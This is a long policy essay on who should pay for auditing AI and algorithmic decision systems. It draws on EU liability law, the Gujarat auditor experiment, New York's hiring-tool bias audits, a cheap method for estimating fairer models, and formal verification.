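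Kleinberg and colleagues want a legal duty to store records, and the rule would add a consequence for breaching it. The ICO and the FCA already treat poor records as a reason to give less weight to an organisation's costs, but only as one factor among several. A fixed rule would be more predictable and would not depend on a regulator taking up the case.

The best objection to this rule is that people would argue about which records a deployer should have kept. A council can't foresee every question, and keeping personal data for years creates a privacy risk. It would also be unfair to hold logs from 2015 to standards written later. The rule would probably need a published list of required records and have to apply only to decisions made after the list came into force.

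The EU's AI Act provides part of such a list. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That seems short for this purpose, because a person refused a job in January might not suspect the software until a news report in September.

Even an unlimited budget may not recover the model that scored the woman if the software company has overwritten it. A rule about the burden of proof, unlike a rule about costs, can determine what should happen then.

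### Shifting the burden of proof

A deployer that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is missing, so it has a reason to pay for an audit.

European discrimination law has for decades let courts hold an employer's opacity against it, including when people made the decisions. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, employees could not tell how the company had worked out their wages. The EU's highest court held that, with a pay system this opaque, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate if women in a relatively large group earned less than men on average. In 2012 the same court held that Galina Meister, a rejected job applicant, had no right to know whom the employer had hired. But a national court could count the employer's refusal to give her any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

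The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), its new Product Liability Directive, extends this approach to defective products and treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU published a correction in May 2026.)

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient too much insulin, and the patient sues the manufacturer. The patient normally has to prove that the pump was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also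 require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are reasonable.

If the evidence still isn't enough, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the pump was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the patient shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.

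Article 10(4) bears most directly on audit cost. It applies if the patient still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or its connection with the harm, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume whichever of these the patient cannot prove, if the patient shows that it is at least likely. An article on the legal site Mondaq explains that claimants have to argue, but not prove, that the difficulties are excessive, and that someone injured by an AI system should not have to explain how the system works.

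The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but usually needs tests to do so. If an audit costs £100,000 and the patient's claim is worth £40,000, the patient would not pay for the audit. If the patient has enough evidence to trigger the presumption, the manufacturer must choose between testing the pump and paying the claim. If the manufacturer has good records, the audit costs £30,000, and it is confident the pump works, testing is cheaper than paying the claim.

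The directive would not help the woman who was refused rent support. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not a refused benefit, loan or job. It also makes only manufacturers and, in some cases, importers and sellers liable, which excludes a council that merely uses software it has bought. A council that developed its own model would count as a manufacturer, but the directive still would not cover the woman's loss.

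### The directive that the EU withdrew

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people claim compensation when someone's fault had led an AI system to harm them. According to the law firm WFW, the Commission warned in its proposal that victims could face "very high up-front costs" and might give up their claims. The table compares the proposal with the law the EU kept.

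| | Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be liable | Manufacturers, some importers and sellers | Anyone at fault, including providers and deployers |
| Harm covered | Injury, damaged property, lost data | Whatever national law compensates |
| Who must disclose evidence | The defendant | Providers or deployers of high-risk systems, even if they are not the defendant |
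| When a claimant can ask | During a lawsuit | Before or during a lawsuit |
| If the defendant fails to disclose | The court presumes a defect | The court presumes a breach of the duty that the evidence was meant to prove |

Requesting evidence before a lawsuit would have helped people with little money learn whether they had a case before they paid for one. They would have needed plausible facts and an earlier refusal from the company. A court could have ordered someone who was not being sued to disclose evidence only if the defendant could not supply it. This might have let someone suing the council get test results from the software company. The Commission also expected the threat of disclosure to encourage companies to keep the records that the AI Act required.

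Under the proposal, if a claimant proved that a deployer had broken a rule meant to prevent the harm, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, the court could also presume that it had. The claimant would still have to prove that the output caused the harm, but would not have to show how the breach had affected the model's output.

Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have made easier. But the proposal excluded harm that followed from a person's assessment when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that the claimant could trace such harm to the person. An official's click on "reject" might therefore have defeated the woman's claim, much as it can under Article 22 of the GDPR.

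In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it did not expect agreement. European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that in May the Parliament's internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary. *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), published by EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers, dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October. The Parliament had gone further than the proposal in 2020, when it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had not been at fault.

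One reasonable objection to these presumptions is that they can make a company pay for harm it did not cause. They may also not lead to an audit. If testing costs £30,000 and each claim is worth £2,000, a company would rather pay up to 14 claims than find out whether its system is faulty. The claimants would be compensated, but the system would keep making the same decisions.

### Who can afford to pay?

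A rule that makes deployers pay would be hardest on small ones. If the council spends £50,000 on records and one audit, and handles 3,000 applications a year for five years, the cost is £3.33 per application. A landlord who spent the same amount to use a scoring model on 40 prospective tenants would pay £1,250 for each. The landlord could go back to written criteria and a file, which would often be the better choice. But if every small organisation did so, only large ones would use AI for these decisions.

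The Product Liability Directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product to agree by contract not to recover damages from that company. Injured people can still claim in full, so the manufacturer carries the risk. A similar rule for audits could require a provider to pay for the main audit of its model, leaving small customers to pay only for a check on how they use it.

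This would also help deployers that can't open the provider's model. Suppose 200 councils use the same software. If each commissions a full audit for £100,000, they will spend £20 million on examining one model 200 times. If the provider pays £100,000 for one audit and each council pays £10,000 for a local check, the total is £2.1 million. (These figures are also invented.)

Small councils could seldom negotiate this for themselves, so the law would need to place the duty directly on the provider. The ICO's new power goes some way towards this by letting it order a report from a "processor", a company that handles personal data on a deployer's behalf, as well as from the deployer. The software company is probably a processor if it runs the model on its own computers for the council, but probably not if it only sells software that the council runs itself.

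Deployers can also pass the cost on. A bank can raise its charges, and a council has to take the money from taxes or other services. With £50,000, the council could give 27 households £150 a month for a year. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the ICO by default responds to data protection failings in the public sector by publicising them and getting them fixed, which it considers more responsible where public funds are involved. The same concern about public funds applies to ordering a council to pay for an expensive report.

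Passing on the cost does have some benefit, though. If the price of a loan includes the cost of checking the lender's model, a lender whose model is simpler and cheaper to check can undercut its rivals. If nobody pays for checks, the people whom the model wrongly rejects bear part of the burden. The incentive to make audits cheaper is weaker in a council because it has no competitors and its departments have separate budgets. If the housing department buys the software but audits are paid for from the council's central budget, the department saves no money by keeping records that make audits cheaper.

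Most people who ask why a model rejected them don't need an audit. The deployer can give each person an explanation for free, and a regulator or court can decide when there is enough evidence to justify an audit. Without that check, free requests could lead to too many audits at £30,000 each, which would be a serious problem. Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive sets a similar condition by requiring a plausible claim before a court orders disclosure. One audit can also serve everyone who asks the same question about the same model, so 500 similar requests might strengthen the case for an audit without increasing its price much.

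A small fee would discourage frivolous requests, but it would also discourage people who have just lost their rent support. It seems better to deal with abusive requests directly. The ICO, for example, can refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests or charge a reasonable fee for them, but it has to show that they meet that description. The 2025 Act extended this rule to requests from anyone.

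### Do audits distract from stronger remedies?

The AI Now Institute's more basic objection is that audits, whoever pays for them, draw attention away from structural changes such as clear limits on what companies may do, although it accepts that they can reveal useful information. An audit requirement is procedural, so a company can comply and treat the bill as a cost of doing business, which is easy for a large technology company. AI Now also notes that Microsoft, Google, Meta and others have promoted their own auditing tools, while the US Chamber of Commerce has called binding rules premature and supported voluntary ones.

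The researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, whom AI Now cites, ask whether a system would be just even if it performed its task perfectly. Even if an audit showed that the council's model predicts rent arrears accurately and treats every ethnic group alike, it would not show whether the council should use those predictions to decide who gets help with rent. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, has declined to audit Facebook as a whole because its harms are too widespread and varied for any simple template.

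This is a good reason not to treat an audit as permission to use a system, but a weaker reason not to require audits. AI Now itself credits independent audits of facial recognition and predictive policing with energising campaigns against those technologies, and arguing for limits would have been harder without that evidence. Those auditors had no contract with the companies they examined. An audit that a deployer commissions and keeps private would help such a campaign much less.

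Making deployers pay could also lead some of them to give up systems they should not have bought. Suppose the council's model saves £15,000 a year in staff time, or £45,000 over three years of use. Records and one audit would cost £50,000, so a council that had to pay for both would do better to let its officials keep reading the files.

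## Do audits paid for by the audited party hold it to account?

A council that pays for its own audit and chooses the auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. The best evidence of how lenient audits can become under this arrangement comes from factories in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to pay for a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures what comes out of the chimney and waste pipe, and reports to the state's pollution board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

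Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to a different audit system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate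 half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges checked a sample of factories under both systems. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| The factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers assigned and paid the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particle limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

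About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or power to about one factory in ten.

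### Would the same changes work for AI?

An AI auditor who wants to be hired again has the same conflict of interest as a pollution auditor. The experiment also suggests that a cheap audit can be an incomplete one. The researchers paid nearly twice the usual price, which had been low partly because auditors skipped some of the work.

Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, and if factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. A government that copied only the central fund might therefore not get the same results.

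Repeat checks would be harder to interpret for AI audits than for factory audits. The limit for particles in factory smoke is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and checkers measure it in the same way. There is no equivalent number for discrimination, so two honest auditors could compare different groups or periods and reach different answers. A mismatch would not prove that either had cheated. But if the council has saved its model and the test data, a second auditor can rerun the first auditor's test and should get the same figures. A repeat reading at a factory can differ from the first because the smoke changes from day to day.

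Repeat checks deter auditors from cheating most effectively when they have many clients. If an auditor falsifies reports for ten factories and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, compared with 20% for an auditor with a single client.

The pollution board in the experiment was also willing to punish factories. More truthful reports might have changed little if the board had ignored them.

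### New York's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may not use an automated tool for employment decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer hires an independent auditor, publishes a summary of the results and tells candidates about the tool.

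The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

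*Null Compliance* (2024) calculates that fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day can reach $547,500 a year for one violation. Employers don't have to publish what they pay for an audit, but suppose one costs $25,000, close to the European Commission's estimate for checking an ordinary system. An employer who cared only about these two costs would buy the audit if the chance of the $547,500 fine were above 4.6%. But publishing a bad result could also invite a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the fine.

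For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for the documents that 391 employers should have posted if the law applied to them. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit report broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered, much as the council could say that an official who clicks "reject" has made the decision.

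This discretion also affects which results people see. The study found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair. It could also mean that employers with worse results decided the law didn't cover them, or kept their audits private.

### What did the New York audits contain?

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% used software to track applicants. Three auditing firms produced more than half of the reports.

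Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios, for different races, sexes and combinations of the two.

Missing data make even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If the tool also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate would fall to 45 / 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for each group and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is unrealistic, but 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8 if the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes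 as the others.

Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases, the auditor gave imaginary applicants randomly generated scores. With enough applicants, random scores will make every group look about equal, whatever the real tool does. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants.

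None of this proves that auditors skewed their results to please clients, because nobody has repeated their measurements the way the colleges did in Gujarat. One auditor did award "pass" marks even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. But most of the problems the researchers describe are possible in audits that follow the rules, so an honest auditor paid from a central fund could still produce an uninformative audit. Cen and Alur note that those rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

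### Who checked the New York audits?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department that enforces the law had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

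The department relied heavily on complaints but seldom received any. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% went to the wrong place. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department hadn't checked whether its system was capturing complaints. Even a working helpline would probably have brought in few complaints, because rejected applicants seldom know whether the law covers the software. An employer could therefore reasonably have estimated its chance of being fined at well below 4.6%.

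This may be changing. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and see demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to businesses, reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and more staff. But the department has many other consumer and employment laws to enforce. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

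Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated tools but does not require bias audits. According to Cunningham and Witt, courts there may consider evidence of testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Employers therefore have a reason to pay for tests, though they may show only the ones with favorable results.

### Europe's platform audits

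The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act cover fewer companies than New York's law, and those companies have less room to decide that they are exempt because the European Commission designates them. Under Article 37, the auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. The company must give the auditor the data and access to premises that the audit requires.

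For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless every opinion is "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The company must also publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information. New York's law doesn't require a comparable response to a bad result.

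Article 37 also includes rules meant to protect the auditor's independence. An auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it. The fee can't depend on the result, and the same auditor can't stay for more than ten consecutive years. But the company still chooses the auditor. Gujarat had a stricter limit of three years, and its auditors still filed false reports.

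Large accountancy firms, which did much of the early work, probably have more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution auditor. But they had to apply the broad standards that the AI Now Institute criticised, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that laws calling for AI audits often don't even define "audit" clearly.

The Commission can investigate platforms without waiting for an audit. In July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out, it told the social network X that X appeared to be breaking the Act, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million. A platform that expects such an investigation has less to gain from a lenient auditor, because a favourable report won't prevent a fine.

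### Audits of DNA software

American police laboratories use software to work out whether a suspect's DNA could be part of a mixture found at a crime scene. One program, STRmix, has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. A laboratory must test such software before using it, so it is checking a system that it wants to use. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* treats this testing as an audit.

A 2020 standard, ASB 018, describes what these audits should cover, partly to set limits on the software's use. For example, an audit might show that the software works for DNA mixtures from up to four people but is unreliable for five. Such limits can affect trials, because American federal courts have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested.

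The study examined five audits of STRmix, totaling more than 280 pages. All five could be read as complying with the standard, but none set limits based on the failures it had observed. The researchers read the requirements as permissively as possible, and only one of the laboratories had claimed to comply, so a strict assessor might have failed some of the audits. Three of the audits were also older than the standard. Around 100 laboratories use the software, so five public reports are a small sample.

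The researchers found a serious gap in how laboratories tested the people who use the software. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. In one audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some true contributors. Two other audits used the correct number, which an analyst in a real case wouldn't know, so they probably made the software look more reliable than it is.

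Several reports showed signs that the software's developer had done part or all of the audit. One began with a memo saying the developer had supplied the summary and data, and the developer held the copyright. This may have saved the laboratory a lot of work, but it meant the company selling the software had helped decide whether it was good enough.

Hiring an outside auditor would reduce this conflict but would not fix the standard. ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. Judges may still find compliance reassuring. In one federal case, the court counted the software's compliance with standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

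### How could auditors depend less on their clients?

*Frontier AI Auditing* is about companies that build the most advanced models, but much of its advice would apply to the council's auditor too. It recommends that auditors' pay should not depend on their findings, but notes that this isn't enough while auditors hope to be rehired.

The paper lists other possible payers, including insurers, regulators, business customers and a fund that the whole industry pays into. It doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best, but it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits of the risks they cover. But an insurer that doesn't cover wrongful refusals of rent support would have little reason to care whether the council's model was fair.

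An industry fund looks more promising for large platforms. The EU already charges them up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income to pay for the Commission's supervision, so a company with a net income of €10 billion could owe up to €5 million a year. The EU could use a similar charge to pay auditors whom the Commission selects.

Repeat checks need not be very expensive. If audits of councils' models cost £30,000 each and a second auditor redid one in five at full price, the average cost per model would rise to £36,000. Random checks would help even if councils still chose their own auditors, though the Gujarat experiment doesn't show how much.

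A further safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In other industries the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fee would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and 11 to stay below 10%. Few companies build the most advanced models, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other work. It also says that lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit.

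Changing who pays doesn't help if the company still controls access. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test their most advanced models, and an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not be invited back. The investigators who examined OpenAI's agents took no payment, but OpenAI still set the limits of their inquiry. A legal right to the necessary access would protect auditors better than having someone else pay them.

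Governments could also require auditors to be accredited. The paper proposes certificates for different specialities and an independent body that could inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. It models this body on the American board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Duflo and colleagues note that the reform that created the board did not fundamentally change auditors' incentives, and that Congress rejected mandatory rotation of auditors. Gujarat also certified its auditors, so the threat of losing a certificate is probably weak unless somebody repeats their audits.

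Strict accreditation could also worsen the shortage of auditors. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced models. It suggests training academics to do audits and letting unaccredited specialists handle narrow technical tasks. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, so their employers could benefit from a larger market. The shortage still seems real, and requiring more audits than auditors have time to do properly would encourage bad ones.

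Publishing audit methods would let outsiders check some of the work. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would post them in one place in a standard format. Employers would also have to keep their old audits online, because some had replaced them at the same web address. Auditors have good reason to keep some test material private, since a developer that sees the questions in advance could train its model to pass. But they can still explain how they chose the tests and what they counted as a failure.

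The auditor of the council's model should report which version they tested, whose applications they used and how many applicants' ethnicity was unknown. A tenants' group could then ask a statistician whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, which would cost far less than commissioning another audit.

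## Will cheaper auditing methods remove the excuse?

If an auditor could check the council's model for £3,000 instead of £30,000, the council would find it harder to object to the price. But the woman benefits only if she can use the cheaper method herself or the council is legally expected to use it. Some new methods need data that only the organisation holds, and British tribunals judge the burden of a request by how an authority works now, which may not include the cheaper method.

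### How can a claimant show that a fairer model exists?

An American who loses a job to a biased model may have to prove that the employer could have used a better one. Courts generally decide disparate-impact claims about employment in three steps:

1. The applicant shows, usually with statistics, that a practice has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
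3. The applicant shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need without undue hardship to the employer.

An applicant who fails at the third step loses, even after proving the harm. An applicant challenging a diploma requirement could suggest a different requirement. But if the employer used a large model that reads CVs and scores video interviews, the obvious way to show that a better alternative exists is to train a rival model that is fairer and equally accurate. This takes computing power, expertise and training data, and the company will probably say that its data are a trade secret.

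*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, by Sarah Cen and five other researchers, proposes a cheaper auditing method in which the applicant trains only small models and uses them to estimate whether a fairer large model could exist.

A graph can show each possible model as a point. The horizontal axis shows the fairness gap between two groups, and the vertical axis shows the loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. A curve called the Pareto frontier joins the models with the lowest loss at each gap. A company whose model is on this curve can narrow the gap only by accepting a higher loss. If its model is well above the curve, the company could make it fairer without increasing the loss.

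Drawing the curve for a large model normally means training many large models, which costs even more than training one rival. The researchers avoid this with a formula for the curve:

loss(*Δ*) ≈ *C*₁ + *C*₂/*N*ᵅ + *C*₂/*D*ᵝ + *h*(*Δ*)

Here *Δ* is the fairness gap, *N* is the number of model parameters and *D* is the number of training examples. The last term, *h*(*Δ*), sets the curve's shape and contains three more constants. Since it does not depend on *N* or *D*, a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. An applicant can therefore learn the shape from small models and calculate how much lower the curve would be for a large one.

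To do this, the applicant trains a series of small models with different penalties for the fairness gap. A heavier penalty produces a fairer model that makes more errors. The applicant plots the results, fits the formula's seven constants to the lowest points, and then enters the size of the company's model and training data. Because there are seven constants, seven small models could be enough, although the researchers' own experiments used 100 penalty settings with three runs of each.

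Suppose the company's model has 100 million parameters, a gap of 12 percentage points and a loss of 0.41. The applicant wants to know whether a model of that size could have a gap of 5 points without a higher loss. The table shows the calculation with invented figures. It uses the common value of 0.5 for *α* and leaves out the company's extra training data.

| Parameters | Size term, *C*₂/*N*ᵅ | Lowest loss at a 5-point gap |
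|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.500 (measured) |
| 40,000 | 0.050 | 0.450 (measured) |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.401 (predicted) |

Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the size term, so the measured drop of 0.05 means the term started at 0.10. The rest of the formula totals 0.40. The predicted loss of 0.401 is below the company's 0.41, so a fairer model with slightly less error should exist.

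The formula also works in reverse. The applicant can enter a gap and a loss to find how large a model would need to be to achieve both. If a much smaller model would have been enough, the company can hardly call the search for it an undue hardship.

### What the company still has to hand over

The applicant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of *N* and *D*. The company can keep the model secret. Both sides should already have the test data, because they need it for the first two steps of the case.

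Mobley's case against Workday shows why that may be optimistic. The court denied the plaintiffs data on applicants to Workday's customers, so they are struggling to get evidence for the first step, and a cheaper third step does not help them yet.

The evidence for the method is also limited. The researchers tested it on 10,000 invented people, each described by 20 numbers. They varied the size of the models but not the amount of data, so half the extrapolation remains untested. The formula fitted the results well, but not perfectly, even when they dropped one of the assumptions behind their proof. It covers only one measure of fairness and one of accuracy. The fairness measure is a sensible choice for court because it resembles the selection rates that American judges already use. But an employer might justify its model by how long its hires stay, which the formula doesn't cover.

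The researchers describe their method as conservative because better models than the ones the applicant finds may exist, and because the formula gives an upper limit on the lowest possible loss. That applies to the small models, but an error in extrapolating from them could favour either the applicant or the company. In the example, if *α* were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the predicted loss for the large model would be 0.420, which is worse than the company's 0.41, and the proof would fail. One fit in the researchers' own experiment used 0.7, and they found that several sets of constants could fit the same points. An applicant would be wise to train models of at least three or four sizes, and the company's expert will certainly ask about this.

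Nobody knows whether a court would accept proof that a fairer model exists from someone who cannot produce that model. If not, the researchers hope the estimate would at least support a request for more evidence. When a judge weighs the expense of disclosure against its likely benefit, the estimate could be a reason to think disclosure would reveal relevant evidence. Private claimants may need the help, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

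The method might do more good if companies used it themselves. Emily Black and colleagues have argued that the law should require companies to search for less discriminatory models before deployment. A company that can run a first check with a few small models cannot easily claim that the search would have cost too much.

### Does a public body have to use AI to search its records?

Ed Surridge asked the Cabinet Office, a UK government department, about preparations to protect people living near woodland from wildfires. The department said it would have to review 3,568 emails, which would take 43 hours at about 43 seconds each. The limit for a ministry is 24 hours. Surridge replied that AI tools could find the information faster.

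In 2024 the First-tier Tribunal struck out Surridge's appeal because it had no reasonable prospect of success. Ashurst's *Reasonable for Cabinet Office not to use AI*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that the tribunal looked at the processes the Cabinet Office "actually used and adopted". The department said it had no AI tools for such a search, and the tribunal accepted this. The tribunal also gave little weight to the AI answers Surridge submitted, because an expert witness has to explain their sources and method, and he could not do so for the AI tool.

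The saving might have been large. Suppose an AI model had picked out 200 emails as possibly relevant. Staff could have read those in 2.4 hours at the department's own speed. They could then have checked a random 300 of the remaining emails in another 3.6 hours. If none of the 300 was relevant, they could be 95% confident that the AI had missed no more than about 1% of the rest, or 34 emails. The search would have taken six hours of staff time and left a small, known risk of missing something. (The 200 is invented, and an AI that flagged half the emails would save much less.)

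The tribunal's rule is partly reasonable, because a department can't search with a tool it doesn't have, and pasting government emails into a public chatbot could breach confidentiality. But it means an authority can keep refusing requests as long as it avoids buying better tools. Under the same rule, a department that already uses AI to search its emails for its own purposes would struggle to justify an estimate based on reading them one by one.

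No later ruling seems to have required an authority to search with AI, though a stronger case could still change that. In April 2026 the First-tier Tribunal (2026) decided that the Health and Safety Executive could refuse Peter Swain's request on cost. In July it accepted the DWP's own estimate in Lotz's case. Authorities still commonly explain the cost by saying that staff must read records by hand. In *AE v The Information Commissioner & Anor*, the Ministry of Justice had told the requester that staff would need to check offender records manually to find out whether it held the information.

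The UK's "reasonable and proportionate" test for access requests can change more easily, because a reasonable search may come to mean one that uses AI tools once most organisations have them.

### Why is ordinary software becoming easier to check than a neural network?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a property for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. A proof used to take so much expert labour that few projects could afford one. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years.

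Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that, in a mathematical model of the computer, the programs cannot crash or misuse memory when given inputs under 64 megabytes through any of 239 specified entry points.

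Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would change the economics of verification. An AI searching for a proof may invent nonsense, but this does little harm because a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs. Few other audit tasks have such a cheap and reliable check on the AI's work.

The remaining expense is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to the specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. Their employer sells verification services, so it has an interest in this part of the work, but the point is sound. If the council's written rules require income below £1,500 a month and the programmer's specification sets the limit at £1,400, a perfect proof will confirm that the program matches the specification, even though the limit is wrong.

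This should help people check benefits software made of ordinary rules. An AI that can navigate unfamiliar code should greatly reduce the 70 hours that the DWP estimated for extracting its code in Lotz's case, if the DWP gives the AI access. The Dutch student-finance agency's formula would also be simple to verify, but a proof that it calculated scores correctly would not have revealed that the scores disadvantaged students with a migration background.

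A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and someone could prove that it does so correctly without learning anything about whom the network rejects. Those decisions depend on parameter values set by training, not on rules written by a programmer. There is also no exact specification of a correct refusal to compare the decisions with, and a council that could write one in full would have little need for the model.

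Researchers can prove some narrow properties of small networks, for example that a lower income never raises an applicant's score if everything else stays the same. But the work grows quickly with the size of the network. A common type of network contains units that switch on or off depending on the input, and 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Clever methods can rule out most combinations without examining them, but this becomes very hard for large models.

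Proofs can still help with a different problem, confirming which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method by which a provider commits to one model and then proves that each response came from it. If the council's software company had done this, the woman could be sure which version had scored her. The method should also expose a developer who secretly answers an auditor's queries with a different model. But such a proof doesn't show whether the model is fair, and the company would still have to keep the old version for anyone to test it.

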